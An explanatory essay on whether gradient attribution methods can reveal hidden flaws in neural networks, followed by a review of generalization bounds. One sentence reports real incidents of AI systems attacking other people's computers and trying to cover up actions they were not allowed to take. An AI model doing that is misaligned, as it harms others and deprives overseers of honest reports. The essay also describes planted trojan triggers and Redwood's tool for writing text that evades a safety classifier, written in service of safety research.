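This is a worst-case result. One awkward pair of functions is enough to prove it, and training might rarely produce anything like *B*. To find out, the team trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of them tabular (wines, credit approval, chess endings, proteins and abalone) and three made up of small images. For 20 test examples per network, they moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10 percent of its range and recorded the model's output. Then they checked whether the attributions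 predicted the direction of the change and whether they predicted unusual sensitivity to the feature.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, simpler methods sometimes did much better, namely the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, and LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs around the input. On images, every method performed close to random guessing. The image tests were harsh because each feature was a single pixel, while people read saliency maps by region. The tabular results are more worrying because the features are things a person would ask about.

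Attributions can also have the wrong sign for very simple models. For *f*(*x*) = *ax*² − *x*, the slope at *x* = 1 is 2*a* − 1. If the baseline data average to zero and their squares average to *m*, a complete method gives an attribution of *a*(1 − *m*) − 1. With *a* = 1 and *m* = ½, the slope is 1 but the attribution is −½. If *a* is drawn from a standard normal distribution and *m* is between ½ and 1, the signs differ more than 28 percent of the time.

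Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach, which is to change the feature and run the model again. Suppose the question is whether a feature has no effect at all or can raise the output by at least ε. The user tries *n* random values within a distance δ and concludes that the feature matters if the output ever moves. This never raises a false alarm, and it catches a real effect with probability

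1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ,

where *L* is the fastest rate at which the output can change. (The chance is lower if the effect appears only at the very edge of the range.) For a watermark that covers ten pixels, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would give a better than 90 percent chance of catching a 1 percent change in output. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

The bigger limitation is that the user must already suspect the watermark. This method therefore can't reveal flaws nobody had thought to look for, which is what people hoped saliency maps would do.

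### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem does not cover plain gradients, which are not complete. At *x* = 3 the gradient of *A* is 1 and the gradient of *B* is −1, so a gradient map distinguishes them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient is reliable for this kind of question if the change is small enough. The theorem also does not apply when the user knows the model is linear, because then the attributions show how it behaves everywhere.

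The gradient's advantage is narrow, though. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if, on a random sample of other inputs, it rules out some model behavior that the prediction alone does not. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because a tiny wiggle in the function at the input can produce any gradient there without changing the outputs on the sample. SHAP is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, which makes predictions through a chain of yes-or-no questions about the features.

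Both methods become informative when the user knows that the model is simple enough, for example that its gradient cannot change quickly or, for a decision tree, that its depth is limited. Günther and colleagues therefore blame the task rather than the algorithms, since an explanation at one point cannot determine an arbitrarily complicated function. This suggests that an engineer who can show that a network is smooth around an input can learn something from its gradient there.

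*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) argues that the axioms are at fault. It shows that if a method is complete and linear and gives no credit to features the model ignores, its attributions for a smooth model equal a version of gradient times input plus a remainder. Under a further continuity condition, the remainder is small when the model is nearly linear. The paper suggests that the known weaknesses of gradient times input, such as its resemblance to an edge detector, may carry over to all such methods.

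They keep only linearity and build attributions from functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. In one version, a feature's attribution is the model's average output when that feature stays fixed and the others vary. This is easy to interpret, but it would again give equal attributions to *A* and *B*, which have the same output at the input.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear, meaning that one nearly determines another, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In taxi data, for example, distance and duration rise together. If a model is trained twice to predict fares, one run may produce a model that relies on distance and the other an equally accurate model that relies on duration. A faithful ranking then changes from one run to the next, so it can't be used to decide which feature matters for fares in general.

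### Cats, dogs and a watermark

These theorems are about what attributions could fail to reveal. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) studied what drives attributions in practice. They made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first, 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats had a faint watermark, so the watermark was a spurious signal. In the second, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, so it was useless for telling them apart. The third had no watermarks.

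The networks trained on the spurious signal used it. On similar pictures, they gave a random dog a higher "dog" score than a random cat about 92 percent of the time. The rate fell to 79 percent on pictures where the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

An engineer would want an attribution method to highlight the watermark much more for networks trained with it as a useful signal than for the others. Five methods, including Integrated Gradients and a relative of SHAP, gave the watermarked area roughly twice the importance of the average pixel however the team had trained the network. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45 to 67 percent of the variation in the area's importance, while its usefulness in training explained at most 3 percent. The methods gave the watermark even more importance for networks trained without watermarks than for the others.

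This casts doubt on a well-known success. In 2019 Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues found that a map for a model that sorted pictures of horses and cars highlighted a photographer's watermark, and they concluded that the model relied on it. They may have been right, but the map might well have highlighted the watermark even if the model did not rely on it.

Clark and colleagues also reversed the color coding, so that darker pixels had larger numbers. The networks classified the pictures about as well as before, but several methods now gave the watermarked area less importance than usual instead of more. For Integrated Gradients, this is probably because the formula scales each pixel's importance by its distance from the baseline. If the baseline is zero, a bright pixel is far from it under one coding and close to it under the other.

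The study used one kind of network, left the methods at their default settings and ignored the signs of the scores. Signs made a large difference in the earlier dispute over Integrated Gradients, so signed maps might do better. The 3 percent effect was statistically significant, so the maps contain some trace of what the network learned, but it is far too faint for someone to see in a single map.

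### Were the methods built for this question?

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) defend the methods by arguing that each failure comes from using a method to answer a question it was not designed for. Every method depends on choices, such as which baseline to compare the input with and what it means for a feature to be missing. Changing the baseline changes the question, so they do not count it as a failure if the attributions change too. Similarly, 1 is the right attribution for both *A* and *B* if the question is how far the output is above the baseline. They propose a ten-item checklist for papers that use attributions, which includes the baseline, the treatment of missing features and the result of a randomization test.

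Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, had made a similar point by comparing explanations to statistics. A city's average income can be accurate and still be the wrong number for someone who wants to know how many people are poor. They complain that research papers hardly discuss how an explanation relates to the questions people have.

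This defense is right about the mathematics, and the checklist would prevent some mistakes. But an engineer looking for hidden flaws does have a definite question, which is whether the network relies on something it shouldn't. Sundararajan and colleagues presented Integrated Gradients as a tool for debugging networks. Sarpong and Commey themselves describe an emerging consensus in medicine that favors complete methods, including Integrated Gradients and versions of SHAP. A doctor might want to know whether a watermark affected a diagnosis, and Bilodeau and colleagues proved that those methods can be no better than guessing on this kind of question.

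## Trials of attribution methods for finding hidden flaws

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether an attribution map would help an engineer discover that a trained network relies on an irrelevant feature. For example, a network that looks for arthritis in knee X-rays might rely on a tag that a hospital adds to its X-rays, without the engineer knowing.

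Earlier evidence was mixed. In one well-known demonstration, researchers used LIME to show that an image classifier recognized wolves by the snow behind them. But in several user studies, people struggled to find such flaws with similar tools. Adebayo and colleagues noticed that the successes often involved flaws someone already knew about or suspected.

### Planting a hospital tag

They trained networks on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of ten dog breeds, after adding a visual signal to the training pictures of one class. In the hand X-rays, which fall into five age groups, they pasted the tag "MGH" onto every picture from the pre-puberty group. For other networks, they used a striped pattern or a blurred background. The blur is hard to notice. To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they added it to pictures the network had put in other classes. They counted the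 network as flawed if it then moved more than 85 percent of those pictures to the altered class. To count as sound, a network had to move less than 10 percent for every signal and class.

The team then made maps with four methods and compared them using SSIM, the visual similarity measure used in the randomization tests. They treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

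Their known-signal score compares the flawed network's map of a tagged picture with an ideal map that shows only the tag, so high is good. The unknown-signal score compares the flawed and sound networks' maps of an ordinary picture. High is bad here, because the flawed network's map would look normal. The false-alarm score compares the two networks' maps of a tagged picture. High is bad again, because the map would look much the same whether or not the network used the tag. These are the results for the hand X-rays:

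| Method | Tag: known | Tag: unknown | Tag: false alarm | Blur: known | Blur: unknown | Blur: false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

The maps showed the tag fairly well to someone who knew to look for it. They did not show the blur even then.

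Guided Backpropagation was best at showing the tag, but its maps also differed least between the flawed and sound networks. This fits the earlier finding that its maps mostly follow edges, since a printed tag has sharp edges.

False alarms were a problem for every method. In the dog photographs, the plain gradient map scored 0.76 for similarity to the ideal tag map when the network did not have the flaw, and 0.71 when it did. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted would have learned almost nothing about whether the network used it. Clark and colleagues found the same problem with their watermark four years later.

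The unknown-signal scores are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps do not reveal a tag the engineer doesn't know about. But three of the methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on the paper's own scale, so the maps of ordinary pictures differed between the two networks. Some of that difference may have nothing to do with the tag, since two sound networks trained from different starting weights would also give somewhat different maps. The score can't separate the two causes, and in practice the engineer couldn't either, because there would be no sound network for comparison.

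### Why an absent flaw leaves little trace

Suppose a network's score for "pre-puberty" is

*S* = *b* + 5 × ReLU(*t* − 0.5),

where *b* is the evidence from the bones and *t* is the brightness of the corner where the tag goes. On a tagged X-ray, *t* = 1. The corner adds 2.5 to the score and has a gradient of 5, so it shows up on the map. On an untagged X-ray, *t* = 0, the ReLU outputs zero and the gradient is zero too. The map is then identical to the map for a sound network with *S* = *b*. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline does no better, because it gives black pixels a score of zero.

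In a real network, the part that detects the tag may never switch off completely, and the network may learn less about bones because it can use the tag. Both effects could alter the maps of untagged pictures, but not in a way that points to a tag.

The engineer also has to pick the right class, because each map explains the score for only one class. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise making maps of pictures that contain the suspected signal, for the class that the signal predicts. But an engineer who can follow this advice already has a specific suspicion and could test it the way the researchers confirmed the flaw, by pasting the tag onto other pictures and running the network again.

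### Two hundred people with and without a warning

The team also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. Some participants saw only the classifier's predictions. Others saw SmoothGrad maps, the training pictures that most influenced a prediction, or the results of TCAV, a method that measures how much a class depends on a concept the user has chosen.

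Without a warning, people who saw only predictions gave the flawed classifier a median rating of 4, and people with SmoothGrad maps gave it a 3. The SmoothGrad group gave the sound classifier a 4, so the maps may have made them a little warier of the flawed one, but a 3 is only the middle of the scale. The warning didn't change the SmoothGrad group's median. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV, which let them test for the signal by name, rejected the flawed classifier, with a median of 2.

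Medians on a five-point scale are a coarse measure. Among people who saw only predictions, those who received a warning rated the flawed classifier higher than the sound one, but this difference is probably noise.

### Sixteen methods against a blank map

One objection to tests like these is that if a spurious signal is common in the training data, an engineer could find it by looking through the data, without any maps. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) therefore used trojans in *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks*. Trojans are hidden behaviors planted in a network so that a particular trigger causes a wrong answer. A trigger can be anything, and it may not appear in any dataset the engineer has.

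The test of attribution methods used four small pictures as triggers. A smiley face made the network label any photograph "bullfrog", and a clownfish made it answer "albatross". A green star made it label wallets as orangutans, and a strawberry made it label red wolves as geese. Each trigger worked on at least 85 percent of the photographs it was meant for. The network's overall accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points, so an ordinary test would probably not have revealed the problem.

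The researchers tested 16 attribution methods on 100 photographs that contained triggers, which is easier than the engineer's real task. They scored each map by its average per-pixel distance from an ideal map with 1 on the trigger and 0 everywhere else. For comparison, they scored an edge detector and a blank map of zeros.

Most of the methods usually beat the edge detector but almost always lost to the blank map. Only Occlusion, a simple method from about a decade earlier, often beat the blank map. It covers one part of the picture at a time and records how much the network's score changes, which is close to the direct test that Bilodeau and colleagues recommended.

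Casper and colleagues caution that a map that scores worse than a blank one could still be informative, because it can alert a person to the trigger without matching it exactly. A simple calculation supports this. The trigger was 64 × 64 pixels in a 224 × 224 picture, so it covered 4,096 of 50,176 pixels, and the blank map's total error was about 4,096. A map that gave every trigger pixel the correct value of 1, but every other pixel 0.1 instead of 0, would have a larger total error of 46,080 × 0.1 = 4,608, even though anyone would see the trigger at once.

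They also point out that the blank map is in another way easy to beat, since a map that marked only one pixel of the trigger would do it.

A later version of the paper scored maps by correlation instead of distance, which would give the map with the faint background a perfect score, and added a second network. Occlusion was again the only method to stand out, this time by consistently beating the edge detector. Five others, including the plain gradient and LIME, beat it only modestly on average. The harsh scoring therefore does not fully explain the poor results.

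Real flaws could be harder to find than planted trojans, because planting a trojan tends to tie the trigger very strongly to the wrong answer. Occlusion is also known to work poorly on features that are very small, very large, or important only in combination.

The same team tested nine feature synthesis tools, which produce pictures that push a network toward a chosen answer. These tools need no photographs containing the trigger, so they suit an engineer who doesn't know what to look for. The team showed the results to 1,000 people, who tried to pick the real trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time, and no single tool raised people's accuracy above 50 percent. That is far from reliable, but the task was harder than the one given to the attribution methods, which started with the trigger in the picture.

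### Reading the maps by machine

An attribution map might contain information about a model's flaw even if people can't see it. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* by training a classifier on the maps.

They first showed that the scores Adebayo and colleagues had used could fail to distinguish a perfect method from a useless one. On a simple task with a stripe as the spurious signal, they constructed ideal maps, which showed exactly what the network used, and maps of pure noise. The known-signal score was 1.000 for the ideal maps and 0.965 for the noise. The unknown-signal score was 0.991 and 0.996, respectively.

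For their own test, the researchers trained 100 flawed networks and 100 sound ones to recognize simple shapes. They used a new set of networks for each of three spurious signals, which were a small square in the corner, a stripe, and noise over the whole picture. They made maps with Integrated Gradients, trained a classifier to tell flawed networks from sound ones using the maps from 70 of each, and tested it on maps from the other 60 networks.

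In theory, the classifier's loss measures how much information the maps contain. If flawed and sound networks are equally common, the lowest possible average loss is 1 − *D* bits, where *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two groups of maps. *D* is 0 if the groups are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. In practice, the classifiers were rarely good enough to estimate *D*, so the team instead reported accuracy, which would be 50 percent from guessing.

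On a dataset of flat shapes, the classifier was right 72 to 83 percent of the time, depending on the signal. On a dataset of three-dimensional shapes, it was right at least 98 percent of the time, even for pictures without the signal from classes unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing obvious in those maps that would have helped a person.

This is good evidence that an absent flaw can leave a trace, so the ReLU example above is too simple. But it does not give the engineer a way to find unknown flaws. The classifier was trained on 70 networks with the flaw it was meant to detect, and anyone able to train those networks already knows what the flaw is. A classifier trained on tags and stripes would be more useful if it could detect a different kind of flaw, but here each classifier was tested only on the signal it had been trained on. It may also have detected a side effect of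 training on altered pictures rather than the network's reliance on the signal. The pictures also showed simple shapes, so the result may not carry over to X-rays.

### Finding the word to change

Attribution has done better at a different task. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, that aimed to make a language model continue stories without ever injuring a character. The researchers trained a classifier to reject continuations that contained an injury, then paid people to write injuries the classifier would miss and trained it on those examples.

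To speed up the writing, they built a tool that highlighted the tokens (words or pieces of words) most likely to affect the classifier's score. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. If *g* is the gradient of the score with respect to a token's embedding *e*, then replacing the token with one whose embedding is *e*′ changes the score by roughly

*g* · (*e*′ − *e*).

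The tool highlighted tokens with a large *g*. When a writer clicked on one, the tool listed plausible replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the score.

Against the original classifier, people took an average of 20 minutes to find a successful example without the tool and 13 minutes with it. Against a classifier that had already been trained on such examples, the tool cut the average from 44 minutes to 26.

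The task suits attribution well because the writer wants to know which small change to a particular text would alter the output, and a gradient can show this sort of thing. Mistakes also do little harm because the writer, unlike the engineer with the X-rays, gets feedback. If changing a highlighted word doesn't move the score, the writer can try another.

It is unclear how much the highlighting contributed. Ziegler, posting as dmz (2022), reported in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the team had not analyzed the parts of the tool separately, so the list of replacements may account for most of the benefit. The project as a whole also fell well short of its goal. With the tool, a colleague took about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10 percent.

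### Gradients inside language models

Researchers who study the insides of language models also use gradients, but to score internal values instead of pixels. One common experiment is to run a model on two prompts, copy an internal value from one run into the other, and see how the output changes. A large model has so many of these values that testing each one separately is slow. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. If a value is *a* in one run and *a*′ in the other, the estimated change in the output *S* is

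(*a*′ − *a*) × ∂*S*/∂*a*.

For example, if the value is 2 in one run and 5 in the other, and the gradient is 0.4, the estimate is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. This is gradient times input with the second run as the baseline. The estimate can be badly wrong when the output doesn't change in a straight line, but researchers can check the largest estimates by actually copying the values.

Work of this kind was still going on in late 2026. The Jacobian lens, a tool from Anthropic, reads out the concepts a language model represents in its middle layers. A Jacobian is a table of gradients that records how each number in one layer affects each number in another, and the lens averages these tables over many positions in a text. In *Circuits Updates* (2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that gradients from some positions are so noisy that they spoil the average, much the same problem SmoothGrad's inventors faced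 with pictures. Their improved version groups similar internal states, fits a separate Jacobian to each group, and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. It also calculates the gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation, one of the older attribution methods from the dispute over the randomization tests. They report, as an early result, that the new lens was better in their evaluations at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

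Such tools are clearly in demand. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team now investigates real incidents, including some in which AI systems attacked other people's computers or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. To investigate these, the team often needs to know what the model was thinking or which parts of its situation influenced its decision, and the second is an attribution question. But the same post describes a move away from trying to explain networks completely, and *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. So circuit analysis, which traces how a network's parts work together to produce an output, is no longer the main goal of either team.

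Gradient attribution was originally meant to help engineers discover flaws that nobody suspected, and it failed at that. At most, it has been partly useful for safety, and only belatedly. Researchers still build tools for language models from it, but there is no good evidence that a safety investigation has depended on one of them.

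## Generalization bounds from uniform convergence

Learning theorists wanted to prove that a trained network's error rate on new data would stay below some limit. Such a proof would provide stronger assurance than attribution methods, which were supposed to help engineers find flaws in a network one at a time.

Theorists working on these bounds mainly wanted to explain why neural networks work at all, though some also had safety in mind. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, listed "guarantees for safety-critical scenarios" among the benefits of understanding generalization. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, hoped their work would eventually help in "critical applications where accuracy must be predictable". Both are passing remarks in long technical papers. Explicit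 appeals to such guarantees are hard to find in the AI safety agendas of 2015 and 2016, so there is little evidence that safety researchers expected much from this work, and it is fairer to judge the theorists mostly by their own goals.

### A limit for one model and for many

Suppose a company tests a finished image classifier on *n* new pictures. Call its true error rate *R* and its error rate on the test *R̂*. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that the test makes the classifier look better than it is by *t* or more:

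Pr(*R* ≥ *R̂* + *t*) ≤ exp(−2*nt*²).

With 10,000 test pictures and a 5 percent chance that the bound is wrong, *t* is about 0.012. If the classifier gets 11 percent of the test pictures wrong, the company can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below 12.2 percent.

The company can't do this with the training pictures, because training picks a model that fits them. A fair coin has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads ten times in a row. But if 1,000 people each flip a fair coin ten times, there is a 62 percent chance that at least one of them gets ten heads, and that person's coin is no different from the others.

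Uniform convergence solves this problem by covering every model that training could have picked. If there are *N* of them, the chance that at least one looks too good by *t* or more is at most *N* exp(−2*nt*²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for *t* gives a bound that holds for all the models at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

*R* ≤ *R̂* + √[(ln *N* + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*],

where *R̂* is now the error rate on the training data. With 1,000 models, 50,000 training pictures and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.01. The true error rate is then at most 1 percentage point above the training error.

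Training a neural network selects from far more candidates. One small version of the Inception network has 1,649,402 parameters. If each takes up 32 bits, the number of possible networks, *N*, is 2 to the power of 52.8 million, and ln *N* is about 36.6 million. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, has 50,000 training pictures. For this network and dataset, the bound is the training error plus about 1,900 percentage points, which is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 100 percent. Reducing the added term to 10 points would take about 1.8 billion training pictures.

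The bound on the gap falls below 100 points only if there are fewer than about 2^144,000 networks to choose from, which is as many as you can tell apart with an 18-kilobyte file. This network's parameters take up 6.6 megabytes.

Theorists have other measures of how much choice training has, and these work even when *N* is infinite. The VC dimension of a set of models is the size of the largest set of inputs that the models can label in every possible yes-or-no pattern. For example, models that call a taxi ride long if it is over *c* miles have a VC dimension of 1. They can label a single ride either way, but no value of *c* makes a 2-mile ride long and a 5-mile ride short. Rademacher complexity measures how closely the models can match random labels.

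### Memorizing random labels

Large networks did well on new pictures despite their enormous number of parameters, so many theorists suspected that they were simple in some way that parameter counts missed. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, put this to the test. They trained standard networks on the true labels and then, with the same settings, on random ones. These are the results without regularization, the name for methods that discourage overfitting:

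| Network and data | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | True | 100% | 76.07% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | Random | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | True | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | Random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

The networks trained on random labels had only memorized them, since guessing would be right 10 percent of the time on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 percent of the time on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories and about 1.3 million training pictures. The networks could memorize labels even for pictures made of pure noise.

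With random labels, the small Inception network's error rate is 0 on the training data and 90 percent on the test data. A bound that depends only on the set of networks, the training method and the number of pictures must be the same for true and random labels, because all three are the same in both cases. To be valid, it must therefore allow a gap of about 90 points between training and test error, which makes it nearly useless for the network trained on true labels, whose gap is only 14 points.

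The argument rules out explanations based on VC dimension or Rademacher complexity. It also rules out uniform stability, a limit on how much replacing one training example can change a model's loss, because that limit does not depend on the labels.

Zhang and colleagues found that regularization, another possible explanation, mattered less than people had thought. Two common methods together raised the small Inception network's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 85.75 to 89.05 percent. On ImageNet, a network with two kinds of regularization still memorized 91 percent of the random labels. AlexNet, however, could not fit the random labels when trained with weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero.

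"Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization" proves that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can fit any labels for *n* inputs of *d* numbers each. For the CIFAR-10 training set, with images cropped as in the paper's experiments, that is about 102,000 weights. The small Inception network tested in the paper has about 16 times as many.

### More data, worse bounds

The experiment left room for bounds that depend on the trained network itself. A network trained on true labels might, for example, end up with smaller weights than one trained on random labels, and so earn a better bound. Several groups proved bounds of this kind. A typical one limits the gap to roughly

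[*Bd*√*h* / (γ√*n*)] × ‖*W*₁‖ × … × ‖*W*_d‖ × dist.

Here *B* is the size of the largest input, *d* is the number of layers and *h* is their width. The margin γ is the least amount by which the score for the right answer exceeds the next highest score on nearly all training examples. ‖*W*ₖ‖ is the most that layer *k* can stretch its input, and "dist" is how far training moved the weights from their starting values.

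Zhang and colleagues had already found a warning sign in a simple linear model fitted to MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Preprocessing the images halved the model's test error, from 1.2 to 0.6 percent, but raised the norm of its weights from about 220 to 390.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked how the newer bounds changed with the number of training examples, *n*. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST until 99 percent of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell roughly as *n* to the power of −0.43, while the bounds rose at least as fast as *n* to the power of 0.68. With ten times as much data, the test error would fall by more than half and the bounds would grow almost fivefold.

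The √*n* in the formula shrinks the bound as data are added, but other terms grew faster. The product of the stretching factors grew in proportion to *n*, and the distance the weights moved grew at least as fast as *n* to the power of 0.4.

A bound that goes up when the error goes down can't be defended the way theorists often defend loose bounds, by saying that the constants are unimportant and the bounds still show what generalization depends on. However, the result depends on how the network is trained. These networks updated their weights after every example, and the bounds behaved better when each update used a larger batch.

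### A simple boundary with tiny bulges

Someone might still find a better formula, so Nagarajan and Kolter looked for examples in which every two-sided uniform convergence bound fails. A two-sided bound limits the gap between training and test error in both directions. They included even bounds that cover only the models training would produce.

In one example, each input has a few numbers that carry the signal and many that are random noise. A linear classifier adds up evidence from both and is right if the total for the correct class is positive. After training, the signal contributes 4. On a training example, the noise contributes about 32, because training has added that example's noise to the weights. On a new example, the noise is unrelated to the weights and mostly cancels out. If each input has about 1,000 times as many noise values as there are training examples, the noise typically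 adds or subtracts about 1. The totals are about 36 on training examples and about 4 on new ones, so the classifier is almost always right.

Reversing the sign of all the noise in the training set changes the total to 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every example wrong.

The reversed training set is exactly as likely to occur as the original, because positive and negative noise are equally likely. A bound that holds with 95 percent confidence can exclude at most 5 percent of possible training sets, but it would have to exclude half of them to avoid covering both a training set and its reversed version. The bound must therefore cover some classifier that is nearly perfect on new data and a dataset on which that classifier is always wrong. It must be at least as large as the gap between those two error rates, which is almost 100 percentage points.

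Nagarajan and Kolter found something similar in a real network. They drew points from two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.1, and trained a network with 100,000 hidden units to tell which sphere a point came from. Its test error fell as they added training data. Then they moved each training point to the nearest spot on the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network got all of these moved points wrong, even when there were about 60,000 of them.

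Pictures of the network's decision boundary show that near random new points it usually runs between the spheres, as it should, but that it bulges around each training point far enough to take in the nearest part of the other sphere. A new point is very unlikely to land in a bulge, so the bulges hardly affect the test error, but a uniform convergence bound has to allow for them. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks generally learn boundaries that are simple overall but complicated at very small scales.

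The proof may not apply to a bound that limits only how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. In the reversed dataset, the classifier does worse on the training data than on new data, which is the opposite of overfitting. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge this important gap, but knew of no easy way to make the existing tools one-sided. They also show that the argument covers PAC-Bayes bounds, an older family that gives tighter limits to models that seemed likely before training. Their result does not rule out useful uniform convergence bounds for networks trained with explicit regularization.

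*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) gets around the problem by applying uniform convergence to a surrogate, a related classifier with some of the noise removed, and then working out how far the surrogate and the trained classifier can differ. This gave useful bounds in examples where a direct two-sided bound fails, so uniform convergence can still be useful indirectly for such models. But *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) points out that these methods need either a surrogate or a restricted problem, and that tight bounds for modern networks on real data were still missing.

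### Ranking ten thousand networks

A vacuous bound might still correctly rank networks by how well they generalize, just as a thermometer that always reads 50 degrees too high can still show which of two days is warmer. Such a ranking would help engineers choose between designs.

Jiang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 image classifiers to test about 40 complexity measures, some taken from bounds and others from experiments. For their main comparison, they varied seven choices, such as depth, width and learning rate, with three options for each, giving 2,187 combinations. Their first score for each measure is a rank correlation, which is −1 if the measure puts every pair of networks in the wrong order.

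A measure can do well on this score by tracking one obvious difference between networks. A measure that tracked depth perfectly and was otherwise random would score 0.36. The paper therefore adds a stricter score, which compares networks that differ in only one choice at a time and averages the results over the seven choices.

| Measure | Rank correlation | Stricter score |
|---|---|---|
| Bound based on stretching factors | −0.54 | −0.43 |
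| VC dimension | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| Number of parameters | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Depth alone | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Path norm, another measure of weight size | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Best sharpness measure shown | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The bound based on stretching factors, the same kind that grew with more data, ranked about three-quarters of the pairs in the wrong order. Sharpness measures, which are closely related to PAC-Bayes bounds, did best. They reflect how easily small changes to the weights worsen the network's performance on the training data.

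Dziugaite and colleagues objected to the averaging because a good average can hide complete failures. They compared pairs of settings that differed in one respect, such as depth or the amount of training data, and tested whether each of 24 measures predicted which setting would generalize worse. Across more than 1.6 million pairs of training runs, every measure was wrong every time for at least one pair of settings.

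Most measures correctly predicted the effect of adding training data. The effects of changing depth and width were much harder to predict, although some PAC-Bayes measures did well in a large share of cases. The evidence on width is limited, because only 328 of about 4,000 comparisons showed a difference larger than the noise.

A measure used as a guarantee should be judged by its worst case, because an engineer wouldn't know whether their network was one of the exceptions. This standard is harsh if the aim is to understand networks, since a good theory can have a few exceptions.

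*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) proves that if a model has enough parameters to fit almost anything, no bound that depends only on the training data and the trained model can be close to the true error rate for every training method and every source of data. Roughly speaking, the same training data and the same model can occur both when the model's answers on new data are right and when they are wrong, so a bound that is safe in the second case will be loose in the first. Even a bound that takes the training method into account can't be tight on all kinds of data if the method works well on some of them. A bound could still be tight for the kinds of data people use in practice.

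### Was the missing idea already in the textbooks?

In 2026 a blog post, *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, reviewed the attempt to explain neural networks with generalization bounds. Its author gives Zhang and colleagues most of the credit for ending that attempt and thinks a later paper by Nagarajan and Kolter finished the job. The author admits that the title exaggerates and, in the discussion below the post, calls for more research on non-classical theory. The discussion also draws a comparison with Lord Kelvin, who estimated that the Sun was about 20 million years old because he didn't know about nuclear energy, an error that more work with the same physics would not have corrected.

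Wilson (2025) argued in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that the missing idea was decades old, and that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did."

The idea is a small change to the bound for *N* models. That bound gives each model an equal share, δ/*N*, of the allowed chance of failure, but the shares don't have to be equal. Suppose we fix a share *P*(*h*) for each model *h* before seeing the data, with all the shares adding up to at most 1. Setting exp(−2*nt*²) equal to *P*(*h*)δ gives

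*R*(*h*) ≤ *R̂*(*h*) + √[(ln(1/*P*(*h*)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*].

Wilson gives larger shares to models that take less space to store. A model that takes *C* bits gets a share *P*(*h*) of about 2^(−*C*), so ln(1/*P*(*h*)) is about 0.69*C*. This term therefore depends on how small a file can hold the trained network, and no longer on how many networks training could have produced.

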